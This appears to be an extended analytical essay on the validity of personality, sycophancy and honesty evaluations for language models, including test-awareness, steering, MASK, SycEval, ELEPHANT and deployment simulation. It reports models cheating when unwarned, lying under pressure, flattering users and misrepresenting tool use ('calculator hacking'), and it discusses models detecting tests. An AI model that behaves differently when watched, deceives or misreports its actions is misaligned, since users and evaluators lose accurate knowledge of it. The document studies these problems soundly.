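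Warning applicants that the employer can identify faking can reduce some kinds of faking in interviews without making applicants think worse of the process. But a warning also tells a model that it is being tested. That may do little harm on a questionnaire, but it undermines a behavioural test, which is meant to show what the model does when nobody has warned it. The line that cut Fable 5.2's cheating to 7 per cent worked much like a warning, and the 34 per cent rate without it is probably the better guide to unsupervised work.

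Explaining the criteria made applicants more authentic, but it carries a similar risk with models. A model that has been told the criteria shows how well it can meet them when it tries. Psychologists call this maximum performance and distinguish it from typical performance. Both are useful, but a character score is usually meant to describe typical performance.

**Less transparent items** are the approach with the best direct evidence in models, which comes from questionnaires rewritten by Song and colleagues. The models still recognised many of the rewritten items. Average F1 fell from .85 to .68 for the Big Five items and only from .70 to .63 for the values items. Larger models generally recognised the original items better, so items that are obscure enough today may not stay obscure enough as models grow.

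### Making the test look like ordinary use

For behavioural tests, the equivalent of a less transparent item is a situation that the model can't distinguish from real work. To measure how close a test comes to this, evaluators can mix 100 test cases with 100 real conversations and ask the model which are tests. The test is easy to spot if the model picks out 80 of the test cases and only 5 of the real conversations, but not if it picks out 80 of each, which shows only that it labels most conversations as tests. Asking the question may itself lead the model to treat a conversation as a test, so evaluators should ask it separately from the behavioural test and, where they can, compare the answers with the model's internal activity.

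The easiest way to get realistic cases is to start from real ones. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists deployment simulations among the company's methods. Starting from real cases should work well for sycophancy, since users often dispute facts and ask for praise. It works less well for rare and dangerous situations, such as an agent finding a password it shouldn't use, because ordinary records contain few of them and evaluators have to invent the rest.

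When evaluators can't make a scenario convincing, they can try to reduce the model's suspicion by steering, which strengthens or weakens a particular pattern in the model's internal activity while it runs. Apollo Research (2026), a safety organisation that tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internals partly for this purpose. Steering has its own validity problem, because weakening the pattern for "this is a test" might also make a model less cautious in general, which would increase misconduct for a reason unrelated to its suspicion of a test. As controls, evaluators can steer an unrelated pattern by the same amount, and check that weakening the test pattern doesn't make the model more reckless on tasks where suspicion shouldn't matter.

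## Checking that scores predict behaviour outside the test

A sycophancy test can be realistic and repeatable without predicting how the model treats users after release. Checking whether it does means comparing its scores with a criterion, an independent measure of the model's behaviour. Researchers have done this several times for questionnaire scores, but mostly with laboratory tasks as the criterion, and comparisons with real use are harder to find.

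### Choosing a criterion

The criterion has to be independent of the test. Supervisors who see applicants' test scores before rating their work may give the high scorers better ratings because of those scores, and the test will then seem to predict performance. Psychologists call this criterion contamination, and it can happen in less obvious ways with language models. The same judge model may score both the test and the real conversations, the same persona prompt may shape both the questionnaire answers and the behaviour, or the questionnaire answers may still be in the conversation when the behavioural task begins.

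The criterion also has to match the claim. If a developer claims that a model doesn't flatter users, a second quiz about disputed dates is a poor criterion, even if scores on the two quizzes agree closely.

| Possible criterion for a sycophancy score | Main strength | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Another sycophancy benchmark | Quick and cheap | Both tests may look staged, so they can agree for the wrong reason |
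| Users' thumbs-up ratings | They come from ordinary use | Users may reward flattery |
| A judge model's labels on real conversations | It can label a very large sample | It repeats its own biases if it also scored the test |
| Trained readers' labels on a random sample of real conversations | Closest to the claim | Expensive, and readers disagree about what is sycophantic |
| Errors left in users' work that the model should have pointed out | Doesn't depend on anyone's impression of the reply | Works only where there is a right answer |

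A noisy criterion can make a good test look useless. If readers label 50 real conversations per model and the true rate of sycophancy is 10 per cent, each model's observed rate has a standard error of about 4 percentage points from sampling alone. This error could easily be larger than the differences between models.

### What personality scores predict in people

Even in people, broad traits predict specific behaviours only weakly. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which the correlation between the two rarely exceeds about .20, compared with about .47 between stated intentions and behaviour. If trait and behaviour both follow a bell curve, a correlation of .20 means that about 56 of every 100 people in the top half on the trait are also in the top half on the behaviour. With a correlation of .47, about 66 would be.

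Intentions predict behaviour better largely because they are more specific. "I intend to go to the gym on Monday" names an action, a place and a time, unlike "I am an organised person". The .47 comes from a 2001 meta-analysis by Christopher Armitage and Mark Conner of the theory of planned behaviour, which holds that people's attitudes, the social pressure they feel and their sense of control shape their intentions, which in turn shape what they do. Many of the studies relied on people's own reports of their behaviour, so the measure of behaviour wasn't fully independent of the measure of intentions. The theory explained 31 per cent of the variance in self-reported behaviour but only 21 per cent when researchers had observed the behaviour or had objective records of it.

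Psychologists have argued for decades about whether such small correlations justify using personality tests in hiring. In 2007 Frederick Morgeson and five colleagues argued that employers should reconsider self-report tests, mainly because the tests predict job performance so poorly. They considered faking unavoidable but a lesser problem. Deniz Ones and colleagues replied that several traits together predict better than one, and that the raw correlations are too low because the measures are noisy. Robert Tett and Neil Christiansen replied that averaging across jobs hides useful predictions. For example, if a trait correlates with performance at .20 in one job and −.20 in another, the average is zero, although an employer could use the trait to predict performance in both.

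Part of this dispute is over which corrections for noise are fair. Suppose a test correlates at .15 with supervisors' ratings, and the ratings have a reliability of .50. Dividing by √.50 corrects for noise in the ratings and gives .21, a reasonable estimate of how well the test predicts actual performance, which is what the employer cares about. Correcting for noise in the test as well, with a reliability of .80, raises the figure to .24, but the employer has to hire using the noisy test. Similarly, a developer can fairly correct for noise in its record of the model's real conduct, but not for noise in its sycophancy score.

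Tett and Christiansen's argument matters for models too. An agreeable model might flatter users more but follow their instructions better, so averaging across behaviours could hide both relationships.

Trait scores also predict behaviour much better when that behaviour is averaged over many occasions. Seymour Epstein made this point in 1979 in response to Walter Mischel's criticism that people behave too inconsistently for traits to predict much. Suppose a trait correlates at .20 with behaviour on any one occasion, and behaviour on any two occasions correlates at .10. The trait's correlation with average behaviour over *k* occasions is then .20 × √(*k* ÷ (1 + .10 × (*k* − 1))).

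| Occasions averaged | Correlation with the trait score |
|---|---|
| 1 | .20 |
| 5 | .38 |
| 25 | .54 |
| 100 | .61 |

A developer who wants to know how often a model will flatter people over millions of conversations can use the bottom row of the table, but a user who wants to know whether the next reply is flattery can only use the top row. The improvement also depends on the occasions being different. Similarly, repeated runs of one prompt can't replace varied prompts.

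### Personas that write social media posts

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) reported the best-known positive result for models in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, which a journal published in revised form in 2025. They gave 18 models two Big Five questionnaires, and in the best models, scores on the two correlated at .90 on average. They also compared the scores with those from 11 other questionnaires. For example, high agreeableness should go with low aggression, and it generally did in the larger models trained to follow instructions.

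One questionnaire might predict another simply because both are questionnaires, so Serapio-García and colleagues had four models write social media posts. Each model played 2,250 characters, created by pairing each of 50 short biographies with each of 45 personality descriptions (five traits at nine levels, from "extremely" low to "extremely" high). Software that infers personality from text then scored the posts. Across the characters, the correlation between questionnaire scores and the software's scores averaged .67, compared with .38 in earlier research on people.

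The same persona prompt produced both the answers and the posts, so the prompt alone could plausibly account for the whole correlation between them. A model told to be extremely kind will tick "agree" on items about kindness and then write a kind post. In 11 of the 12 models tested, the trait level requested in the prompt correlated at .80 or more with the questionnaire score. For the four models that wrote posts, the requested level correlated with the personality in the posts at .68 to .82 on average. If these two correlations were .90 and .75, and the prompt was the only link between answers and posts, the answers and posts would still correlate at .90 × .75, or about .68, close to the observed .67. This comparison is only rough, since each prompt set the level of one trait while the .67 covers all the characters.

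Researchers could check this by testing whether, among the 50 characters whose prompts request the same level of agreeableness, those with higher questionnaire scores write more agreeable posts. If they don't, a developer who already knows the prompt learns nothing more from the questionnaire. The human correlation of .38 isn't a fair standard either, because nobody had instructed those people to have extreme traits, and the extreme differences between characters make a high correlation easier to get.

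The result shows that these models can apply a character description consistently in two kinds of writing, which is useful to people designing chatbot characters. It provides very little evidence about whether an ordinary assistant's questionnaire answers predict its behaviour.

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLM “Self-report”?*, compared chatbots' questionnaire scores with ratings from people who had talked to them. They built 500 GPT-4o chatbots with different personality prompts and had one person talk to each, in tasks such as a job interview or planning a trip. Scores from three questionnaires correlated with one another at .85 on average. Their correlation with the users' ratings was about .58 for agreeableness and below .50 for every other trait.

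In the job interviews, users could easily tell whether a chatbot was agreeable. They rated those designed to be agreeable 4.20 out of 5 and those designed to be disagreeable 1.57. But when chatbots helped people learn about a topic, users rated the high- and low-conscientiousness versions almost the same (4.20 and 4.17). Either the prompt hadn't changed the chatbot's behaviour or the task gave it no chance to show the change. Noise in the ratings could also explain some of the low correlations, but with only one rater per chatbot, nobody can estimate how much.

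### Self-reports and laboratory tasks

Models without assigned characters provide a harder test. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, questionnaires on the Big Five and on self-regulation. They then adapted tasks that psychologists use with people:

- Risk-taking: the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, gaining points for good cards and losing them for bad ones.
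- Bias: the model pairs names from two social groups with positive or negative words.
- Honesty: the model answers factual questions and states its confidence, then reviews each answer and states its confidence again. Han and colleagues scored both how well confidence matched accuracy and how consistent it was.
- Sycophancy: the model gives its view on a moral dilemma, then sees the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion. The score is how often it switches.

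Each model completed everything under 27 combinations of system prompt, temperature and random seed. About 24 per cent of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52 per cent were in the direction expected from research on people, close to the 50 per cent that chance would give.

The direction of the correlations is better evidence than the share that are significant. If a trait and a behaviour truly correlated at .20 across a model's runs, a test with 27 independent runs would find a significant result only about one time in six, so many non-significant results should be expected. But the correlation would have the right sign about 84 per cent of the time, and almost all the significant results would have the right sign. Using several traits at once, as Han and colleagues did, makes the sign less certain, but having the right sign 52 per cent of the time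 is still far from the human pattern.

Larger models had more links in the expected direction, with 64 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68 per cent for GPT-4o and 82 per cent for Qwen 235B, but only Qwen's result was clearly better than chance. With 12 models tested, that one result could be luck or an early sign that links improve with size. The study left out reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering.

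A more basic limitation is that the cases were runs of one model, so we can learn almost nothing from them about differences between models. Contreras did compare models, and found almost no relation between the models' self-reports and people's ratings of their behaviour.

Han and colleagues' experiment with personas avoids some of this problem because it deliberately changes the models' self-descriptions. They told the models to be agreeable, using three styles of prompt, and tested whether they could tell from the scores which runs had the persona. A rise of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the persona was present by roughly 37 to 81, depending on the prompt style. A similar rise in sycophancy multiplied the odds by only 0.95 to 1.4. A self-regulation persona also changed the questionnaire answers but had no reliable effect on risk-taking.

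In its lay summary for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, *The Personality Illusion* describes the effect of personas on behaviour as "much weaker" than their effect on self-description. That wording fits the evidence better than "no effect", since one style of prompt had a small but significant effect on sycophancy.

### One conversation or two

Han's team had used broad traits, which predict specific behaviours poorly in people as well. Kocielnik and Han therefore led a second study to test whether more specific questions would predict behaviour better. They tested 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1, on the same four kinds of behaviour. Alongside the Big Five, they used questionnaires based on the theory of planned behaviour. Where a Big Five item might be "I see myself as someone who is cautious", an item from these questionnaires might be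 "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully."

They also varied whether the model answered the questionnaire and did the task in one conversation or two. With two conversations, the model did the task without its earlier answers in context. The table gives the average correlations, using attitude as the predictor for honesty and intention for the rest.

| Behaviour | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Consistency of the behaviour between the two |
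|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .45 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
| Risk-taking | .22 | .12 | .41 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |

Big Five scores failed to predict behaviour even when the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation. For honesty, sycophancy and risk-taking, the more predictive of the two traits chosen for each task correlated with behaviour at only .06 to .07. Of the 88 correlations across models, traits and all four tasks, three were statistically significant, fewer than the four or so expected by chance, and only one of the three was in the expected direction. Unreliable questionnaires can't explain much of this weakness, because correcting for a reliability as low as .50 would raise a correlation of .07 only to .10.

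For sycophancy, the correlation of .47 matches the human figure for intentions, but the two measure different things. The human figure compares people with one another, whereas Kocielnik and colleagues compared 54 runs of each model. In half the runs the questionnaire was about judging independently, and in the other half it was about deferring when uncertain. They scored the behaviour by how well it fitted the policy in the questionnaire. A positive correlation can therefore mean that a model endorses one policy more strongly than the other and also follows it more closely. It doesn't mean that models with stronger intentions to be independent are less sycophantic than other models.

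### Why the link may be priming

A language model generates each reply from everything earlier in the conversation. If it has just answered several questions about its intention to judge independently, those questions and answers can affect its next answer much as an instruction to be consistent would. Psychologists call this kind of influence priming.

The evidence for priming is strong for sycophancy. When a questionnaire about independent judgement came first in the same conversation, 99.7 per cent of the sycophancy scores were at the bottom of the scale. Qwen3 235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 almost never deferred when tested in the same conversation as the questionnaire, but deferred most or all of the time when the task had its own conversation. Their self-descriptions changed much less. Across all the models, sycophancy self-reports from the two set-ups correlated at .59, while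 the behaviour correlated at −.02.

An evaluator who gave the questionnaire first could therefore greatly underestimate the model's usual sycophancy and overestimate how well its self-report predicts its behaviour. The questionnaire might be an easy way to reduce sycophancy in that conversation, but an evaluator who wants to measure ordinary behaviour should run the task separately.

The correlation for honesty fell less after the separation, from .67 to .53. This is the most encouraging result in the study, but the task measured whether confidence was justified and stable, not whether the model said what it believed. The two versions of the questionnaire also involved different outcomes, one matching confidence to accuracy and the other keeping confidence steady. If models endorsed one policy more and also happened to score higher on its outcome, the correlation could be positive even if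 their attitudes didn't track their honesty. Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge that this structure prevents a clean check and call the result provisional.

The bias result was also stable, but in the wrong direction. Kocielnik and colleagues compare it to people who try hard to suppress a prejudice and end up showing it more. Suppression may not be needed to explain the result, because most of the models paired names and words in stereotyped ways whatever the questionnaire had been about. If they also endorsed "unbiased" categorisation more strongly than "intuitive" categorisation, the correlation would be negative anyway.

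The averages also hide large differences between models. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive overall correlation in separate conversations (.65 and .66). Qwen3 235B's correlation fell from .72 in the same conversation to −.14 in separate ones. A developer can't assume that a questionnaire validated on one model will work on another.

Assigning characters to the models generally made their self-reports more consistent between conversations, but not much better at predicting behaviour. When 30 character descriptions replaced changes in temperature and system prompt, the correlation between intention and sycophancy rose only from −.07 to .09, and the correlation for honesty fell from .53 to .38.

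### Agreeable characters and sycophancy

Shah and colleagues studied 275 characters in 13 small open models, and their findings seem to contradict Han's result. In nine of the models, characters with higher agreeableness scores agreed significantly more often with users' opinions. On average in those nine, the more agreeable half of the characters scored about three-quarters of a standard deviation higher on sycophancy than the less agreeable half. The largest effect is 2.33 standard deviations in the abstract but 1.28 in the results.

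Shah and colleagues compared characters with one another, while Han and colleagues compared an agreeable persona with a default one. Most of the models Shah and colleagues tested, including Llama 3.1 8B, agreed less often when playing a character than without one. Llama did so with nearly every character, including the agreeable ones. An agreeable character can therefore be more sycophantic than a quarrelsome one and still be no more sycophantic than the ordinary assistant.

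The two tasks also measured different behaviour. Han's models counted as sycophantic if they abandoned an answer they had already given, and Shah's if keyword-matching software judged that they had agreed with a user's opinion. A character described as accommodating may well open with "I see your point" before disagreeing, and the software could count that as agreement. As with the social media posts, one character description also shaped both the questionnaire answers and the behaviour. The correlation is good evidence that these models can play agreeable people, but much weaker evidence that an agreeableness questionnaire could screen an ordinary assistant for sycophancy.

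### Tasks validated on people

Many behavioural tasks may not measure the traits they are supposed to reveal. In *ActTraitBench*, Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this by testing their tasks on people first. In one task, the respondent is buying a plain office cup for 99 points. They say how many more points, from 0 to 99, they would pay for an artistic version that works no better, and explain their choice. GPT-5.4 converts the number and explanation into a score for aesthetic sensitivity, which is part of openness.

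Over three rounds of revision, Yang and colleagues kept only the 11 tasks whose scores correlated significantly with people's questionnaire answers. The correlations ranged from .21 to .54. Because the researchers selected tasks by these correlations in samples of only 47 or 94 people, the correlations would probably be somewhat lower in a new sample. All the participants answered in Chinese, so the tasks might work differently in other languages.

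The researchers then tested 14 models, converted the behavioural scores to the human scale, and squared the difference between each model's self-reported and behavioural score on each trait. The average squared difference was .445 for people. It was higher for eleven of the models, reaching 2.17 for MiniMax M2.5. GPT-4o's was only .283, lower than the human average, although Yang and colleagues write that the consistency of advanced models "universally" falls far behind that of people.

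A small gap can also be misleading. The smallest, .189, was for Qwen3 1.7B, whose self-reports on all five traits were close to 3, the middle of the scale. As Yang and colleagues recognise, a model that gives middling answers to everything will look consistent. Conversely, a questionnaire on which every model scored exactly one point too high would have a large gap but could still rank the models perfectly.

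For choosing between models, the more useful question is whether those with higher self-reports also behave more in line with the trait. Correlating the published averages across the 14 models gives these results:

| Trait | Correlation between self-report and behaviour |
|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | .45 |
| Openness | .07 |
| Agreeableness | −.10 |
| Extraversion | −.17 |
| Neuroticism | −.42 |

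The average is about −.03. With only 14 models, several of them related, even the .45 and −.42 could easily be due to chance. But the table gives no reason to think that a model that describes itself as agreeable will behave more agreeably than other models, even on tasks chosen because they work for people.

Yang and colleagues also had each model state its personality and plan how to act consistently with it before choosing, which reduced the gap by about 17 per cent on average across 13 models. This may help someone build a character. As a check on self-reports, it has the same flaw as putting the questionnaire and the task in one conversation, because the evaluator tells the model to produce the agreement that the evaluator wants to measure.

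### Comparing tests with real use

All these criteria are still tests. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) proposes that developers judge evaluations of AI agents by predictive validity, meaning how well a ranking of models holds up outside the sample that produced it. The standard is sensible, but the proposed checks use held-out, cross-subset and adversarial comparisons, which an evaluation could pass without anyone looking at how people use the models. The proposal also hasn't been tried on real data yet.

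*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four models released between August 2025 and March 2026. It compared the results of two kinds of pre-release test with how the models behaved in real use after release. One test used difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The other was a deployment simulation, in which the new model wrote the next reply in an ordinary conversation that a user had begun with an older model.

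For nine kinds of prohibited content, such as hate and harassment, the researchers checked whether each test correctly predicted a rise or fall in the real rate from one model to the next. That rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The difficult prompts correctly predicted the direction in 7 of those cases, and the simulation did so in 12.

The difficult prompts did a little better than 7 out of 13 suggests. Three of the six misses were for extremism, where the test found no failures in any model and so couldn't detect a change. Without those, the prompts were right in 7 cases out of 10. But scoring every model zero is itself a problem, because the real rate of extremist content went from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies, then to 0.8 and 4.6.

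The level of a score on difficult prompts is even less informative about ordinary behaviour than its direction. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the failure rate for hate rose from 11.7 to 15.9 per cent on the difficult prompts, and from about 11 to 38 per 100,000 replies in real use. GPT-5.1's failure rate on the difficult prompts was therefore about 400 times its rate in real use.

Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation's predictions with the assumption that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories but no better on the overall measure they had chosen in advance. Among the 11 categories where behaviour had changed substantially, it was more accurate in 8. Its worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The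 simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Any developer who claims that a character test predicts behaviour should also compare its predictions with the previous model's rate, because successive models are often similar and even a useless test can look accurate.

The study is a limited guide to character scores. Its 20 categories included some related to honesty, such as deceiving users about tool use, but the comparison with difficult prompts covered only prohibited content. Neither test produced a trait score. The same kind of judge model labelled both the simulated and the real replies, so a consistent mistake in its labels would appear in both and make the prediction look more accurate than it was.

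### What a study of a trait score would need

To test a sycophancy score in the same way, evaluators would have to predict before release which model should flatter users more and by roughly how much, and record that prediction. They would then draw real conversations at random, not just those users had reported. People who didn't know the test scores would label some of these conversations, and any judge model that labelled the rest should differ from the one that scored the test.

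The sample would have to be large. To have the usual 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a sycophancy rate of 10 per cent from one of 12 per cent, an evaluator would need about 3,800 conversations from each model. Rare behaviour requires far more, since something that occurs 35 times per 100,000 replies would appear only once or twice in 3,800 replies.

Evaluators would also have to allow for differences between the models' users. Suppose two models match the sycophancy rates found for Claude, 18 per cent when the user pushes back and 9 per cent otherwise. If users push back in 10 per cent of conversations with one model and 50 per cent with the other, the overall rates will be 9.9 and 13.5 per cent. A sycophancy test that correctly rated the models as equal would seem to have failed to predict their behaviour. Randomly assigning users to models or comparing the models within each type of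 conversation would solve this.

A developer with private records can do most of this. Outside researchers usually can't, but they can do some of it with public conversations. Williams and colleagues repeated their simulation using WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. It correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9 per cent of comparisons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Recent private data gave more accurate predictions, but anyone can run the WildChat version on any company's model.

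## Judging published evaluations against these standards

Most published tests of language models skip several of the checks described so far. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks to see how well their developers had supported their claims. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences up to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model narrowed them to 522. Twenty-nine experts then judged which papers qualified and answered 21 questions about each benchmark they kept.

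| What the benchmark's developers did | Share of 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Offered some evidence that the benchmark was valid | 53.4% |
| Compared it with other benchmarks of similar attributes | 35.2% |
| Compared it with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

Contested concepts accounted for 47.8 per cent of the definitions. Bean and colleagues give the example of "harmlessness" from alignment benchmarks, which made up 8.1 per cent of the sample. The 53.4 per cent is a generous count because it includes developers who only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Two people who reviewed the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (an average kappa of .52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), so the percentages are approximate.

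The review also excludes tests that companies publish without peer review, where most claims about the character of current models appear. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) moves the field from counting shortcomings towards measuring construct validity itself.

### MASK: does a model say what it believes?

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, tried to separate honesty from knowledge. Each of their 1,500 test cases concerns a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent. The test has three steps:

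1. A "pressure prompt" gives the model a reason to say something false, for example in a press statement.
2. The researchers ask about the same fact neutrally, three times. If the fact is a yes-or-no matter, they add two indirect questions. Consistent answers count as the model's belief.
3. A judge model extracts what each answer asserts, and a program compares the statement with the belief. A contradiction counts as a lie.

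In one of the six kinds of test case, the prompt supplies the facts, so the researchers skip the second step.

This procedure separates lies from honest mistakes, but the scoring is less satisfactory. The honesty score is 100 per cent minus the percentage of lies, so a model also gets credit for evading the question, refusing to answer or having no consistent belief. The fourth and fifth columns below are calculated from the published results.

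| Model | Lied | Explicitly honest | Honesty score | Lies as a share of clear answers | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.1% | 13.9% | 86.9% | 49% | 23.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% | 47.6% | 73.4% | 36% | 82.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28.0% | 21.6% | 72.0% | 56% | 72.1% |
| Grok 2 | 63.0% | 14.2% | 37.0% | 82% | 72.5% |

Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, has the highest honesty score of all 32 models in the published results, largely because it lacked the knowledge needed to lie. When it gave a clear answer, it lied about half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B have almost the same honesty score, but Claude was explicitly honest more than twice as often.

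Across the 32 models, the honesty score correlates with factual accuracy at −.70, or −.54 counting only clear answers. Ren and colleagues similarly found that models trained with more computing power had lower honesty scores (a rank correlation of −.60), but the relationship was weaker when they left out facts on which a model had no belief. Their conclusion that larger models are no more honest is therefore better supported than the claim that larger models are less honest.

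They also ran each pressure prompt ten times on most of the models and counted the share of prompts on which a model lied at least once. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this share rose from 26.6 per cent with one run to 42.1 per cent with ten. If the model had been equally likely to lie on every prompt, the share would have risen to about 95 per cent (1 − .734¹⁰). The model must therefore lie fairly consistently on some prompts and hardly ever on others, so the choice of prompts matters much more than the number of runs. The benchmark's large set of 1,500 prompts is a strength in this respect.

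To check the scoring, Ren and colleagues labelled 150 cases by hand, and their labels matched the automated verdicts in 86.4 per cent of them. They also asked GPT-4o, after it had answered the pressure prompts, whether it had told the truth. Its replies matched the benchmark's verdict in 83.6 per cent of the cases that were clearly honest or clearly lies. This is less impressive than it looks, because a model that always said it had lied would have matched about 67 per cent of these verdicts, the share of GPT-4o's clear answers that were lies. GPT-4o could also see its earlier answer, so it may just have checked that answer against the facts.

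Better convergent evidence comes from a separate test of preferences, in which models chose between outcomes such as returning a lost wallet and falsifying a financial report. Models that had stronger preferences for the honest outcomes also lied less (a correlation of −.52). This correlation is respectable for two such different methods, although model size could affect both measures.

Some test cases ask the model to write disinformation or to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods. These measure more than honesty, because a model that complies may be too willing to follow harmful instructions, which is a different fault from deceiving the person it is talking to. The definition of lying requires an intention to mislead, but Ren and colleagues build that intention into the scenarios rather than testing whether the model has it.

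The percentages also can't be read as rates of lying in ordinary use. The researchers chose only prompts that drew a deceptive answer from a model, which is a sensible way to build a hard test but guarantees a high lying rate.

Scores have since risen close to the maximum. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of its April 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, reports a MASK score of 95.4 per cent, the same as the previous best. If Anthropic used the standard scoring, 4.6 per cent of answers were lies, while the automated and manual verdicts in the original study differed on 13.6 per cent of cases. Small differences between models at this level therefore cannot be interpreted. The improvement since Claude 3.7 Sonnet is too large to dismiss for this reason, but it could come from greater honesty, more evasion or training on similar prompts. Publishing the share of explicitly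 honest answers would at least show how much of the improvement came from evasion.

### SycEval: giving way on facts

SycEval, which Aaron Fanous and colleagues published in 2025, tests whether a model changes its answer to a maths or medical question when a user disputes it. The researchers mark the model's first answer, then argue for a wrong answer if it was right and for the right answer if it was wrong. Their objections range from plain disagreement to a quoted source. In another version, the objection comes before the model answers.

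SycEval tested GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and reported sycophancy in 58 per cent of cases. The model ended up with the right answer in 44 per cent of cases ("progressive" sycophancy) and the wrong one in 15 per cent ("regressive" sycophancy). About three-quarters of the reported sycophancy was therefore a model accepting a valid correction.

Accepting a correction can still be sycophantic if the model would have accepted any correction. An evaluator therefore needs to measure separately how often a model abandons right answers and how often it abandons wrong ones. Suppose one model abandons 80 per cent of its wrong answers and 20 per cent of its right ones, while another abandons half of each. The first mostly tells good objections from bad ones, while the second gives way equally often whether it is right or wrong. But if each model starts with equal numbers of right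 and wrong answers, both change 50 per cent of their answers, so a combined score can't distinguish them.

The overall rates ranged from 57 per cent for GPT-4o to 62 per cent for Gemini, a small gap compared with the effect of moving one formatting instruction in the experiments by Gupta and colleagues. Fanous and colleagues found that models that had given way continued to do so in 78.5 per cent of cases as the objections escalated. But this was within one conversation, so it doesn't show that the models would give way on other questions or with other wording.

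The format is also easy to recognise. A dispute with an increasingly insistent user over a textbook maths problem resembles many published tests and would be easy to train on.

### ELEPHANT: preserving the user's self-image

*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu et al., 2025) introduced the ELEPHANT evaluation for conversations with no answer key. It defines social sycophancy as excessive preservation of the user's "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image a person wants to maintain. A chatbot can preserve face by praising the user or by avoiding criticism and firm advice.

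The researchers asked eight models 3,027 personal questions, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer showed any of four behaviours. It judged answers that people had written to the same questions in the same way.

| Behaviour | Models | People | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring the user without criticism | 76% | 22% | 53 points |
| Using indirect or hedged language | 87% | 20% | 67 points |
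| Suggesting only coping or reflection, not a change in the situation | 53% | 17% | 36 points |
| Accepting the user's assumptions | 90% | 60% | 30 points |

(The first difference reflects rounding.) The average difference is about 47 percentage points. The abstract reports this as "47% more than humans", which understates the gap because the models' average rate is about two and a half times the human rate.

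For the fifth behaviour, the researchers used 4,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They took the top comment as the correct verdict. When the top commenter said the poster was at fault, the models cleared the poster 42 per cent of the time on average, with individual models ranging from 18 to 65 per cent.

Cheng and colleagues checked the judge unusually carefully for a study of this kind. Three annotators labelled 150 answers for each behaviour, and the judge agreed with their majority verdict at least 83 per cent of the time. The sample contained equal numbers of the judge's yes and no labels, so it can be used to estimate how the judge's errors affect the results. If each kind of label is right 83 per cent of the time, the models' true rate of accepting the user's assumptions would be .90 × .83 + .10 × .17, or 76 per cent,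 and the people's would be 57 per cent. The difference would shrink from 30 points to 20.

There is more doubt about whether these behaviours are sycophantic. The largest difference is in indirect language, and the experts whom Ye and colleagues surveyed considered a deferential tone barely sycophantic. A polite chatbot with sound judgement would score badly on this measure. Chatbots could also score worse because they usually write longer answers than people on forums do, and a longer answer has more chances to contain a reassuring sentence. If each sentence had a 10 per cent chance of being reassuring, a three-sentence answer would include at least one 27 per cent of the time and a 15-sentence answer 79 per cent of the time.

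The human answers can't establish how much reassurance is excessive, because forum users may be too blunt, and Cheng and colleagues explicitly don't treat them as ground truth. A later version of the benchmark includes a neater test, which presents the same moral conflict from each side. In 48 per cent of cases, models told both parties that they weren't in the wrong. A model that does this is clearly adapting its verdict to the user, whether or not the forum was right about who was at fault.

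That version covers 11 models and four dimensions (validation, indirectness, framing and moral judgement). Its averages aren't directly comparable with those from the other version. *Sweet Talkers* (2026), a study of relationship advice, also describes the four dimensions.

Gemini's opposite rankings on SycEval and ELEPHANT are weaker evidence of a conflict than they seem. ELEPHANT tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model than the Gemini 1.5 Pro tested in SycEval, so the studies differ in the model tested as well as the behaviour measured. Running both benchmarks on the same 20 or 30 models would be a much better test of how closely the two kinds of sycophancy are related.

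### Character in the system cards

Developers test far more behaviours than any of these benchmarks do, and they test current models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes them as the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards on Fable. The system card covers both, and its alignment sections include honesty, self-serving bias, conduct during pilot use, and tests by AISI (Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

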